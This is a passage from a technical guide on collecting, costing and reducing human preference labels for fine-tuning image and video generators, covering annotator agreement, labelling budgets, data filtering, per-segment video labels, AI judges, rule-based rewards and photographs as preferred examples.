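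Annotators can also provide both kinds of label in one sitting. In *Z-Reward*, they first score each image, then compare images from the same prompt and adjust scores that fall within the same broad band. The final scores are absolute but still reflect small differences between images.

### How many people per item

Annotators often disagree. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) had three people score each image out of five. All three gave the same score for about 25% of the images and were within one point of each other for about 85%. Agreement also depends on how different the samples are. In HPDv2's test set, people agreed 93% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65% of the time when comparing images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 1.4. This matters for fine-tuning because GRPO compares samples that the same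 model made from the same prompt, and these are often close in quality.

A simple model for estimating the benefit of extra judges is that every pair has a right answer, and each judge independently finds it with probability a. Two judges then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so the 65.3% agreement between ImageReward annotators corresponds to a = 78%. If a is instead the accuracy of the final label, and labels are wrong at random, the value of a labelled pair for training is roughly proportional to (2a − 1)².

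| Judges per pair | Majority finds the right answer | Training value per judgement, relative to one judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 100% |
| 3 | 87% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 47% |
| 9 | 97% | 32% |

If new pairs cost nothing, a fixed number of judgements is therefore most useful with one judge per pair. But new pairs require new samples, and by the same calculation, three judges per pair are better value than one when generating a pair costs more than about 1.5 times as much as a judgement. At $30 an hour, a ten-second judgement costs 8.3 cents. Generating two FLUX images with 25 steps takes about 19 seconds of processor time, or 5 cents at the on-demand H100 price from the previous section, so one judge is better value. If annotators were paid $3 an hour, three would be better value.

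Errors in a test set distort every later comparison, so it makes sense that HPDv2 used one judge for training and ten for testing. For HPDv3, Ma and colleagues used 9 to 19 judges throughout and trained only on pairs with over 95% confidence. Annotator agreement averaged 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2. Some of that gain may come from easier pairs, since HPDv3 compares high-quality photographs with the output of old generators. The confidence filter also removes many close comparisons of the kind a reward model has to score during fine-tuning.

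There is little direct evidence on majority votes. In a test on 40 ImageReward prompts, researchers agreed with a single annotator 65.3% of the time and with the annotators' majority 73.4% of the time, as expected from the simple model. But single annotators matched the majority only 53.9% of the time, less often than they matched each other, which is hard to explain. In the same project, increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised the reward model's accuracy modestly, from 63.1% to 65.1%.

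The model above also counts every disagreement as a mistake, but some disagreements reflect differences in taste. Pick-a-Pic records an anonymous identifier for each user, which makes it possible to distinguish the two. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a personal reward to the choices of each of the 631 most active users and tests it on 50 held-out pairs per user. Keeping only the majority vote would discard this information, so a team that may want to personalise its generator should store every vote with a user identifier.

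### Estimating the labelling bill

The basic cost of labelling is

cost = items × judges per item × seconds per judgement × hourly wage / 3,600

Published wages for labelling differ by about a factor of ten. Wu and colleagues paid labellers 20 yuan an hour, about $2.80 at the time, and checkers 25 yuan. The annotators who compared images for *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) earned $30 an hour. Some estimates use a price per comparison instead. *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) assumes $0.05 per comparison and arrives at $47,950 for the 959,000 preferences in the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Volunteers gave those preferences, so the figure is an estimate of what it would cost to replace them. The number of usable labels may be lower, since *FestDPO* (2026) counts 851,293 pairs in that version.

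Judging times are harder to find. The supplement to *HPSv3* reports average times of 9.56 and 5.74 seconds for two example pairs, and individual answers took between 1 and 23 seconds. At these average speeds, the assumed price of $0.05 per comparison works out to $19 to $31 an hour, which fits the higher of the two wages.

The examples below assume 50,000 pairs and three judges per pair. For images, they allow each judge 10 seconds to make one overall choice. For video, they allow 20 seconds to watch two five-second clips twice, then 5 seconds for each of three questions.

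| | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per judgement | 10 | 35 |
| Hours of work | 417 | 1,458 |
| Cost at $2.80 an hour | $1,170 | $4,080 |
| Cost at $30 an hour | $12,500 | $43,750 |

At the higher wage, the image labels cost at least three times as much as the compute for the FLUX run in the previous section ($1,100 to $4,000). At the lower wage, labels and compute cost about the same. But the same labels can be used for several training runs.

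Larger datasets take more time and money to label. Under the same assumptions, labelling the 182,000 VideoAlign pairs would take 5,300 hours and cost $159,000 at $30 an hour. The HPDv3 training set includes 652,000 newly annotated pairs. If the two example pairs are typical, labelling all 652,000 with nine judges per pair would have taken about 12,500 hours, not counting the pairs that failed the confidence filter.

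The formula also leaves out hiring, checking and settling disputes. Wu and colleagues' entrance test may have added nearly a quarter to the number of rankings, and checkers went over at least 10% of the work. Liu and colleagues sent disputed pairs to a reviewer. If any two judges agree 65.3% of the time on a question with two answers, three judges are unanimous only 48% of the time, so the reviewer has to look at about half of the pairs, and more if there are several questions. A first budget should therefore add a third to a half to the basic cost, although the share for hiring falls as the project grows.

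### Fast crowds

Rapidata, which sells access to annotators through mobile apps, offers another way to reduce labelling costs by giving very short tasks to very many people. The company's own paper, *Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), compared four image generators using more than 2 million votes collected in a few days. The 144,292 participants came from 145 countries and gave about 15 votes each. A session of up to three comparisons took 12.5 seconds on average. Every comparison received 26 votes, so careless answers had little influence on the result.

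To catch inattentive people, the app mixes in questions with an obvious answer and makes anyone who responds too fast wait five seconds. These checks measure attention but not skill. Participants get no training and only a few seconds per pair, so the method is a poor fit for detailed rubrics. A phone screen may also hide faults in fine texture.

The preference question also leaves out the prompt, so people vote for the picture they like even if it shows the wrong thing. A separate question asks how well the picture matches the prompt, and a reward model trained only on the preference votes would learn nothing about following instructions. The two-button design also gives people no way to report a broken image. After finishing the study, the researchers discovered that an error had corrupted the Stable Diffusion images for 19 of the 282 prompts. Annotators could have flagged these images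 on the first day if the form had included a box for defects.

Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen suggest that crowds this fast could judge samples while a model trains, and the voting rate gives the idea some support. If "a few days" means four, votes arrived at about six per second. The FLUX run produced 384 images per iteration. Pairing them and collecting five votes per pair would take 960 votes, or 160 seconds at that rate, slightly longer than the iteration. Over 300 iterations, that is 288,000 votes. The researchers call their method cost-effective but give no price. At $0.05 per vote, the total would be $14,400, several times the cost of the compute. They also don't test how quickly a small batch of votes comes back, which would determine whether the processors sit idle.

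### Why labels age

A reward model learns from the faults and strengths of the generators in its dataset. As generators improve, some of those faults disappear and viewers start to notice other things. Liu and colleagues built their dataset for this reason. They argue that a reward model trained on earlier video datasets, which contained mostly short, low-resolution clips, may miss fine detail and long movements while penalizing glitches that newer generators rarely produce. Their own labels now have the same problem, since the newest generator they cover dates from September 2024.

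The HPSv3 supplement allows a rough estimate of how well older image preference labels work for newer generators. Ma and colleagues trained the same reward model on different datasets and tested each version on HPDv3, which includes newer generators. The version trained on HPDv2 was right 82.3% of the time on HPDv2's own test set but only 66.6% of the time on HPDv3. Training on Pick-a-Pic gave 64.9% on HPDv3 and training on ImageReward gave 63.4%, compared with 76.9% for the full mixture that includes HPDv3. Age probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the datasets also differ in their annotators and instructions, and the full mixture had the advantage of including labels from the same source as the test.

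Before paying for a new dataset, a team can check whether its old labels are still useful. It generates 1,000 pairs with the current model, collects five judgements for each pair and counts how often the existing reward model picks the majority's favourite. At 10 seconds per judgement and $30 an hour, this costs about $420. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop like those in the HPSv3 tests.

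## Getting more from each human label

Many of the labels a project pays for add little to training. In Pick-a-Pic, most pairs contain two images that a reward model scores almost equally, and in a video project described below, about two-thirds of the comparisons ended in ties. Developers can reduce the number of labels they need by choosing more informative pairs, asking annotators about samples from the current model, asking narrower questions, or using choices people make anyway.

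### Keeping only the most informative pairs

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built a filter called FiFA that picks a small part of an existing dataset. They then train the generator on it with Diffusion-DPO. FiFA gives each pair the score

f = |r(c, x_w) − r(c, x_l)| + α · q(c) + γ · log‖e(c) − e_k(c)‖

and keeps the K pairs with the highest scores. The first term is the gap between the two images according to a reward model r, such as PickScore. A small gap suggests that another annotator could easily have chosen the other image. In the second term, q is a language model's rating of the prompt, out of ten, for clarity, suitable difficulty and freedom from harmful content. The third term is the distance between the prompt's embedding e(c), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and that of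 its k-th nearest neighbour, so unusual prompts score higher. Yang and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 and K to 5,000, with at most five pairs per prompt unless that leaves too few.

The detailed results in the FiFA paper support a weaker claim than its abstract, which reports better results with less than 0.5% of the data and 1% of the GPU-hours. FiFA kept 5,000 of Pick-a-Pic's 850,000 pairs, which is 0.59%. GPU-hours fell to 1% for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) but only to 24% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts and GPU-hours on Nvidia A6000 processors, including the time FiFA takes to score the data.

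| Dataset (scorer used by the filter) | Generator | GPU-hours: all data, filtered | PickScore: start, all data, filtered | HPSv2 score: start, all data, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 56.2, 13.6 | 20.82, 21.19, 21.64 | 26.26, 26.37, 26.95 |
| Pick-a-Pic (PickScore) | SDXL | 1,760.4, 18.3 | 22.23, 22.73, 22.76 | 26.85, 27.32, 27.42 |
| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52.4, 12.5 | 20.82, 20.91, 20.90 | 26.11, 26.46, 27.03 |
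| HPDv2 (HPSv2) | SDXL | 1,640.4, 17.2 | 22.28, 22.32, 22.24 | 26.85, 26.98, 27.26 |

The GPU-hours fell because the runs were short. SDXL trained for 100 steps of 128 pairs each, or 12,800 pairs counting repeats, and a run of that length would take about as many GPU-hours on any pairs. The filter helps by making such a short run enough. A random subset did worse in a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters.

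The choice of reward model also affects the result. Selecting pairs with HPSv2 raised SDXL's HPSv2 score more than training on all the data did, but left its PickScore slightly below the original model's. Human votes are therefore better evidence than either score. On 400 prompts with three annotators each, people preferred the SDXL model trained on filtered Pick-a-Pic data 54.8% of the time and the one trained on the full dataset 37.0% of the time.

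None of this reduced the number of labels, because PickScore and HPSv2 had been trained on the full datasets. But the formula uses the absolute gap, which doesn't depend on which image people preferred. A team that already has a reward model could therefore rank 50,000 unlabelled pairs and pay people to judge only the top 5,000. Under the previous section's assumptions for images, that would cut the labelling cost from $12,500 to $1,250. The team would still have to generate all 50,000 pairs, which takes about 260 GPU-hours with FLUX. The main FiFA experiments don't test this approach.

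Because FiFA uses the absolute gap, it also gives high scores to pairs in which the reward model strongly favours the image that people rejected, and keeps them in the training set. The human label in such a pair could be a careless click or a useful correction of the reward model, and FiFA can't distinguish the two. Sending these pairs to a second annotator would be a cheap precaution.

Filtering also reduces coverage. The selected Pick-a-Pic pairs use about 2,000 of the 59,000 prompts. When Yang and colleagues selected by the gap alone, word entropy, a measure of vocabulary variety, fell from 8.05 in the full dataset to 7.18. Adding the diversity term raised it only to 7.46. A rare subject can disappear if all its pairs have small gaps. But losing some prompts was also an advantage. Training on all of Pick-a-Pic made harmful images more common for three neutral prompts about women and girls,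 while training on the filtered data made them rarer than in the original model.

### Asking people while the model trains

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids outdated samples by having a person judge new ones in every round of training. It works on one prompt at a time. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 64 or 128 images, and the person marks each as good or bad, then picks the best of the good ones.

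A small network then learns a representation in which the good images lie close to the best one and the bad images lie further away. Each image's reward is its similarity to the best image, which turns a yes-or-no answer into a graded score. The generator trains on these rewards with DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues. In the next round, the generator starts from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, and half of the new batch is based on the best image. In a test on one prompt, the success rate was 91% with the graded reward and 78% with a reward of one or zero.

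The main comparison is between HERO and D3PO, an earlier method that also uses human judgements during training. Both were used to correct deformed hands for the prompt "1 hand". With HERO, 34.2% of hands were normal after 1,152 judgements, compared with 33.3% after about 5,000 with D3PO. Hiranaka and colleagues took the D3PO figure from that method's own paper, so different people decided what counted as a normal hand.

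HERO used 512 judgements for each of the other prompts. The baselines were the original model, the same model with a prompt that GPT-4 had rewritten, and DreamBooth, which fine-tunes a generator on a few example images, in this case the four that the evaluators liked best.

| Subject of the prompt | Original model | Rewritten prompt | DreamBooth | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hand | 11.9% | 7.5% | 28% | 34.2% |
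| One blue rose in a vase | 35.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 80.7% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42.2% | 36.5% | 45.3% | 75.0% |
| Narcissus reflected in water | 40.6% | 27.6% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41.2% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 99.5% |

A method that needs less human labelling nearly matches HERO on two of these prompts. For the mountains, rewriting the prompt succeeds 93.8% of the time and needs no human labels. It makes sense to try a better prompt and a few example images first, and to ask for hundreds of judgements only if both fail.

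HERO needs little labelling for one prompt but doesn't scale to many. At 10 seconds per image, 512 judgements take 85 minutes and cost $43 at $30 an hour. Repeating this for 1,000 prompts would cost $43,000, more than three times as much as labelling 50,000 pairs with three judges each. Some of what the model learns carries over to related prompts. After training on one prompt to reduce nudity, the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%. That test also reused the saved noise, so the new weights may not account for all the gain.

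Keeping processors waiting for human labels can cost more than paying the annotator. One person needs about 11 minutes to judge 64 images, and the processors sit idle during that time unless another job can use them. The idle time costs little for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one processor. On 32 H100s at the on-demand price, 85 idle minutes would cost about $460, more than ten times the annotator's pay.

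### Using each judgement more than once

Online methods usually discard samples and their labels after one round. Zhu, Shrivastava and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF*, keep them longer and also change how training divides credit between denoising steps. They report needing up to six times fewer reward queries than standard methods.

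The replay part stores samples from the last three rounds. In each round, the model trains on its new samples and again on the stored ones whose rewards were furthest from average, whether good or bad. In the workshop version of the paper, each of four processors generates five new samples and replays four old ones, so 20 queries provide 36 training samples.

The other part changes the weight of each denoising step. DDPO gives every step equal credit for the final reward. Zhu and colleagues model the steps' contributions as independent, normally distributed quantities that add up to the final result. The expected share of step k is then

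σ_k² / Σ σ_i²

where σ_k² is the variance of that step's contribution. A step with a variance of 4 gets four times as much credit as one with a variance of 1. Measuring these variances means finishing many images from the same intermediate point, which is too slow to do during training. The method therefore weights each step by the squared change it makes to the compressed image.

Zhu and colleagues added both parts to three existing methods, DDPO, DPOK and B2-DiffuRL, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 45 animals as training prompts. After 4,000 queries, the average ImageReward score on other animals rose from 0.48 to 0.53 with DDPO alone and to 0.71 with DDPO plus both parts. To check whether replay helped only by adding more updates, they also tried repeating samples from the current round and, separately, raising the learning rate. Replaying the most extreme samples worked better than either.

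The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in queries. A replayed sample needs no generation or scoring, but updating the model on it takes as much compute as updating on a new one. If training covers all 20 denoising steps, the formula from the section on compute gives about 60% more passes per round. Six times fewer queries would then mean roughly 3.8 times less compute.

The workshop experiments used automatic scorers for all queries: two measures of JPEG file size, an aesthetic score, HPSv2 and ImageReward. Unlike people, these always give the same image the same score. Suppose an annotator marks 10% of a batch as good. Each image marked good then scores 3 standard deviations above the average and each of the others 0.33 below it, so replay will mostly select the images marked good. One image marked good by mistake could influence several rounds of training. Having a second person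 label the images chosen for replay would reduce this risk and require few extra labels.

*Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes another way to reuse labels for video. The method pairs a stored clip that people have already judged with a new clip that the current model generates for the same prompt. The new clip counts as the loser if people preferred the stored clip in its original pair, and as the winner if they rejected it. Each old label can produce any number of new pairs, but no one has judged the new clips. As the generator improves, some new clips will be better than the old winners, and training will push the model away from them. The method therefore suits the early part of a training run, or a dataset whose preferred clips are far better than anything the model can make.

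### Labelling video second by second

Comparing two whole videos wastes much of annotators' effort. For *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) generated two five-second clips for each of 30,000 prompts and asked people which was better, but only about 10,000 of the pairs had a winner.

These labels also favoured clips with little movement. Current video models make clean slow clips but often produce distorted limbs or flicker when people move fast. Annotators tend to choose an almost still clip over a lively one with faults, and a generator trained on these choices learns to produce less movement. On MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts about dynamic human actions, an automatic measure of movement fell from 83.7 to 72.6 after ordinary Diffusion-DPO training.

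The DenseDPO team's solution is to give both clips the same movement. It takes a real video x, adds two different samples of noise ε₀ and ε₁, and lets the model remove the noise:

x₀′ = (1 − η)x + ηε₀ and x₁′ = (1 − η)x + ηε₁, with η between 0.65 and 0.8

The early denoising steps decide the overall layout and movement. Because generation starts partway through, both clips inherit these from the real video and differ mostly in detail. The annotator can no longer choose a still clip over a moving one, so the label reflects faults. Both clips in a pair must have the same η. When it differed, the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the noise level instead of learning what people liked.

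Clips with matching motion can also be compared in one-second segments. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment. A single label for such a pair would reward the faults in the winner's bad segments. *DenseDPO* applies the preference loss to each segment separately, favouring whichever clip won that segment, and ignores ties. More than 80% of pairs had at least one usable segment, while about a third of pairs were usable when annotators judged whole clips.

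| Training data | Pairs shown to annotators | Text match | Visual quality | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.680 |
| Independent clips, one label each | 30,000 | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.535 |
| Aligned clips, one label each | 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.652 |
| Aligned clips, one label per second | 10,000 | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.680 |

The scores come from the reward model VisionReward on 128 prompts with difficult motion. In a human study on the same prompts, raters clearly preferred the segment-trained model for movement and rated it about equal to the ordinarily trained model on everything else.

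Labelling 10,000 pairs second by second took about as much annotator time as labelling 30,000 whole pairs, so although the paper describes this as using a third of the labelled data, the saving is in generating the clips. The method needs a third as many clips, and each takes about 73% of the usual denoising steps, so producing the data takes roughly a quarter of the compute. Training takes the same compute as before. The ordinary and aligned versions each took about 16 hours on 64 A100 GPUs, or 1,024 GPU-hours, and segment training used the same settings.

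For the same annotator hours, the model keeps its movement. In a test with 5,000 pairs, shortening the segments to half a second doubled the labelling cost for similar results. The accuracy of the labels mattered more than their number. Reversing 40% of the winning and losing labels reduced visual quality from 0.376 to 0.250, while using half as many pairs reduced it only to 0.305.

Aligned pairs require a suitable real video for each prompt and are less varied than independent samples. Training on them can also damage the parts of the picture that both clips got right. Diffusion-DPO lowers the model's error on the winner and raises it on the loser. These effects should cancel where the two clips match, but a fault in one area also worsens the network's predictions elsewhere, so the push away from the loser is stronger than the pull towards the winner. Wu, Kag and colleagues measured this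 imbalance on FLUX.1-dev, using 5,195 real images whose centres they had blurred. The imbalance in the areas they left untouched grew with the strength of the blur. Ignoring tied segments removes some of this harm, but not when a fault covers only a small part of a segment.

Reward models can also pick up the bias towards still clips. DenseDPO froze 10,000 generated videos by repeating a single frame. VisionReward scored the frozen version higher about 70% of the time, compared with about 18–20% for VideoAlign. VisionReward learns how much weight to give each quality from people's overall choices, whereas VideoAlign averages its separate scores. This is another reason to ask annotators separate questions, even if the generator will never train directly on their labels.

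### Using choices that people make anyway

A service with many users already receives signals about which images they like, such as clicks, downloads and likes. These take no paid labelling time, but they rarely form pairs of a preferred and a rejected image. A like identifies one good image but no worse one to compare it with, and an image may have no likes only because nobody saw it.

Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, offer a training method, Diffusion-DRO, that fits this kind of data. It needs only a set of preferred images, and the model generates the images to compare them with. In simplified form, the loss is

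L = ‖ε̄ − ε_φ(x̄_t)‖² − ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε_φ(x_t)‖²

Here x̄_t is a preferred image with noise ε̄ added, x_t is a partly denoised sample from a recent copy of the model, ε_θ is the noise predicted by that copy, and ε_φ is the noise predicted by the model being trained. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images. The second pushes the model away from its earlier outputs. A threshold stops the push once the model separates preferred images from those outputs well enough, and the copy is refreshed at regular intervals.

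Wu, Ruan and colleagues report that their model's images scored higher on PickScore than those of leading methods more than 70% of the time, and that the model also did better in user studies. These results support training on preferred images alone, but they aren't evidence that clicks or likes from a live service would work as well, because the method trains on a curated set of good examples.

The method also replaces human work with compute. Generating each comparison sample takes, on average, half the denoising steps. With a 50-step sampler and no guidance, one training example needs about 34 passes, compared with 8 for a stored pair in Diffusion-DPO. The extra compute is worthwhile if the alternative is paying for new comparisons, but not if suitable pairs already exist.

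Selection bias is the main problem with real user signals. People who give up after seeing deformed hands leave no likes, so the faults that drive users away may be missing from the data. The most active users contribute the most signals, and popular images get more likes partly because more people see them. Yan and Cheng add that users often work out what they want by generating and revising, so an early click may reflect a passing idea rather than the result they wanted.

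The order in which a service shows images also biases clicks, but this bias is easier to correct. Suppose that 20% of users always take the first of two images without comparing them. If the images are equally good, the first one wins 60% of the time, and training the reward model on more clicks only reinforces this false difference. Showing the images in random order removes the bias, but the careless clicks still add noise. If careful users pick the better image 78% of the time, as in the previous section's simple model, the average click is right 72% of the time and has 64% of the training value of a paid judgement. The clicks are still good value for a service that collects thousands of them a day at no extra cost.

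## Replacing human labels with AI judges, rules and real images

Clicks and likes still require people to look at the samples. A developer can remove that step too, by having software judge the samples or by using existing good images as the preferred examples. The labels then cost little more than the compute used to produce them, so the main concern is whether people like the trained generator's output.

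### Asking a vision-language model

An AI judge is a vision-language model that receives a prompt with one or more samples and returns a score or a choice. Wu, Huang and colleagues used one to build VideoPrefer, a dataset of 135,000 preferences, in *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024). They collected 14,000 prompts, most written by users of video generators, and four clips for each. OpenAI's GPT-4V gave every clip one to five points each for following the prompt and for quality. The clip with more points counts as preferred.

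Wu, Huang and colleagues first tested GPT-4V on videos that people had already judged. It agreed with them 69.65% of the time, compared with 64.71% for Gemini Pro Vision and 53.20% for the open model LLaVA 1.6. The researchers consider GPT-4V reliable because qualified annotators agree with each other about 70% of the time, but three of the four papers they cite for that figure are about text from language models. The test also covered only how well videos matched their prompts, while half of VideoPrefer's scores concern quality.

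The reward models trained on these labels provide stronger evidence:

| Video preferences used to train the reward model | Average accuracy on three human-labelled test sets |
|---|---|
| None (HPSv2, an image reward model) | 59.3% |
| About 92,000 human choices | 65.8% |
| 135,000 GPT-4V choices | 66.4% |
| Both | 67.5% |

The machine labels worked about as well as the human labels, even though the human labels came from the same three collections as the test sets. However, there were more machine labels, and all three video reward models started from the weights of HPSv2, which was trained on human judgements of images.

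GPT-4V was most accurate when it saw eight frames per clip. A five-second clip at 16 frames a second has 80 frames, so a judge that sees eight evenly spaced ones would have a more than 50% chance of missing a hand that deforms for a quarter of a second. This kind of judge is better suited to checking whether the right things happen in a video than to catching flicker.

### Agreement with people on newer generators

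GPT-4V and the clips it judged are now old. A more recent result for images is HPSv3's 76.9% agreement with people on HPDv3. For video, the benchmark *VBench-2.0* (2025) splits quality into 18 dimensions and uses AI judges for most of them. The judges answer narrow yes-or-no questions. If a river should turn from blue to brown, the questions for the vision-language model LLaVA-Video-7B are whether the river is mostly blue at first, whether it is mostly brown at the end, and whether the colour changes.

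*VBench-2.0* reports close agreement with human votes in every dimension for four generators: HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX-1.5, Sora and Kling 1.6. This comparison uses each generator's overall share of wins, which is an easier test than judging individual pairs. Four generators have only 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would match the human one about 4% of the time. Averaging also hides mistakes. A judge that picks the better clip 60% of the time can rank two generators correctly over several hundred clips, but it would mislabel 40% of the pairs if used to produce training labels.

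Vision-language models did not reliably interpret terms such as "microgravity", so the benchmark's questions describe visible effects instead, such as liquid floating in blobs. Some questions still let incorrect videos pass. When an animal should move from one side of an object to the other, the judge checks only the starting and final positions, so a clip showing two animals can pass. This error may be tolerable in a benchmark, but a generator trained on the same questions could learn to add the second animal.

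### Ranking images with existing reward models

Existing reward models can also label new images. RankDPO, the method in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, starts with 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade each generate an image for every prompt. Five scorers (HPSv2.1, PickScore, ImageReward, MPS and VQAScore) then compare the four images in pairs. The share of comparisons an image wins determines its rank.

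Training applies a preference loss to each pair, multiplied by the weight

Δ_ij = |2^φ_i − 2^φ_j| × |1/log(1 + τ_i) − 1/log(1 + τ_j)|

Suppose the four images win 14, 9, 6 and 1 of their 15 comparisons. The pair of best and worst images gets 19 times as much weight as the pair of middle two. Close pairs, which the scorers are most likely to get wrong, therefore have little influence.

The paper estimates that a dataset like this costs about $200, compared with nearly $50,000 for the human labels in the second version of Pick-a-Pic. Generating and scoring the images took 10 GPU-days on A100s, so the estimate implies a price of 83 cents per GPU-hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total would be $480, about 1% of the cost of the human labels. Training SDXL on the dataset took another 128 A100 GPU-hours.

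The table shows how SDXL did on DPG-Bench, a set of long, detailed prompts. Both scores are automatic.

| Training labels | Prompt following (DSG) | Visual quality (Q-Align) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 74.65 | 0.72 |
| Random | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Human choices from Pick-a-Pic | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| HPSv2.1 alone | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Five scorers, ordinary pairs | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| Five scorers, RankDPO weights | 79.26 | 0.81 |
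| Five scorers, RankDPO weights, SDXL images only | 78.40 | 0.74 |

These results don't show that machine labels are better than human ones, because Pick-a-Pic's images are also older and lower in resolution. When all the images came from SDXL, most of the gain in visual quality disappeared, so that gain probably came from imitating the other generators. Random labels produced about a quarter of the improvement in prompt following that labels from five scorers did. The results do support replacing an old human-labelled dataset with newer images and machine labels. In a study with 450 prompts, people also preferred the RankDPO model to both the original SDXL and the version trained on human choices.

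Some scorers predict people's choices much better than others. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested four on images for 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. PickScore gave the higher score to the human favourite 74% of the time, ImageReward and HPS 62% each, and an aesthetic scorer only 52%. PickScore had an advantage because the sample came from its training data.

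### Rules that check the answer

For some prompts, a program can check the image against the prompt without any preference labels. If the prompt asks for a sign reading "OPEN", optical character recognition (OCR) reads the sign, and the reward depends on how many letters are right. A common formula divides the number of letter corrections needed by the length of the text and subtracts the result from one, with a minimum score of zero. A sign reading "OPFN" would score 0.75. The GenEval rule uses an object detector instead.

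Training on rules can improve skills that training with preference scorers barely affects. RankDPO raised SDXL's GenEval counting score from 0.39 to 0.46, but its position score fell from 0.15 to 0.14. In the Flow-GRPO experiments described earlier, training on the GenEval rule itself raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's overall score to 95%. This is only a rough comparison because the two models differ.

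Many prompts, such as "a melancholy harbour at dusk", have no correct count or spelling for a rule to check. Even when a prompt does, the rest of the picture can get worse because the rule doesn't measure it. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with an OCR reward. Text accuracy rose from 58% to 91%, but expert evaluators found the images less attractive than the original model's, a case of reward hacking.

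Mao and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a second term:

R = λR_rule + (1 − λ) sim(x, x_ref)

where sim measures how similar the generated image x is to a good reference image x_ref for the same prompt. Text accuracy stayed at 91%, and the evaluators found the new images more attractive than those from the OCR reward alone in 85.3% of comparisons. A rule therefore works best alongside a reward for overall appearance.

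### Photographs as the preferred examples

In many human-labelled pairs, both images have faults, and the label says only which is less bad. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, use professional photographs as the preferred images instead. They create the rejected images by damaging the photographs:

1. Take 25,096 photographs from HPDv3 and keep the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness.
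2. Find the main subject of each photograph and have an old inpainting model, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, redraw that area from the caption. The new version usually has visible faults.
3. Discard pairs in which PickScore finds little difference, which leaves 4,041, and keep the 512 whose photographs have the highest PickScore.

Training has two stages. Diffusion-DRO, the method from the previous section that needs only preferred images, first moves the generator towards the photographs. Diffusion-DPO then trains it on the pairs. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the second stage alone raised the HPSv3 score from 5.98 to 6.11, the first alone to 6.83, and both together to 7.33.

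| Generator | Training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Image quality (DeQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 851,000 human-labelled | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 from photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | None | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
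| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 851,000 human-labelled | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 512 from photographs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Training on photographs matched or beat training on human labels on every measure shown. The HPSv3 results deserve less weight, because that scorer was trained on HPDv3, the dataset the photographs came from. In a study with 18 participants, people also preferred the photograph-trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to the human-labelled one. In the published breakdown, it won on 9 of 15 anime prompts and 10 of 15 concept-art prompts. A coin toss would produce at least 9 wins out of 15 about 30% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a preference in either style. It beat the original model more clearly, winning on 11 of 15 prompts in each style.

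Using only 512 pairs saves labelling but not training compute. Preparing the pairs took at most about 52 GPU-hours on an RTX 3090. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first training stage alone took 1,600 steps of 256 examples each, so it used each photograph about 800 times, each time comparing it with a newly generated image.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored higher on all six measures when the preferred images were popular AI-generated pictures from the sharing site Civitai rather than photographs, reaching 21.57 on PickScore and 8.67 on HPSv3. Winning images from Pick-a-Pic also beat photographs on five of the six, but left technical image quality slightly below the original model's. People selected all of these images, which may matter more than whether they came from a camera. A service could therefore use its own most-liked images, subject to the selection bias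 described in the previous section.

### Self-play against an earlier copy

Self-play also needs only one good image per prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' SPIN-Diffusion, a frozen copy of the generator makes an image for each prompt. A new version of the generator then trains on pairs in which the dataset's image is the winner and the copy's image is the loser. After each round, the new version replaces the copy.

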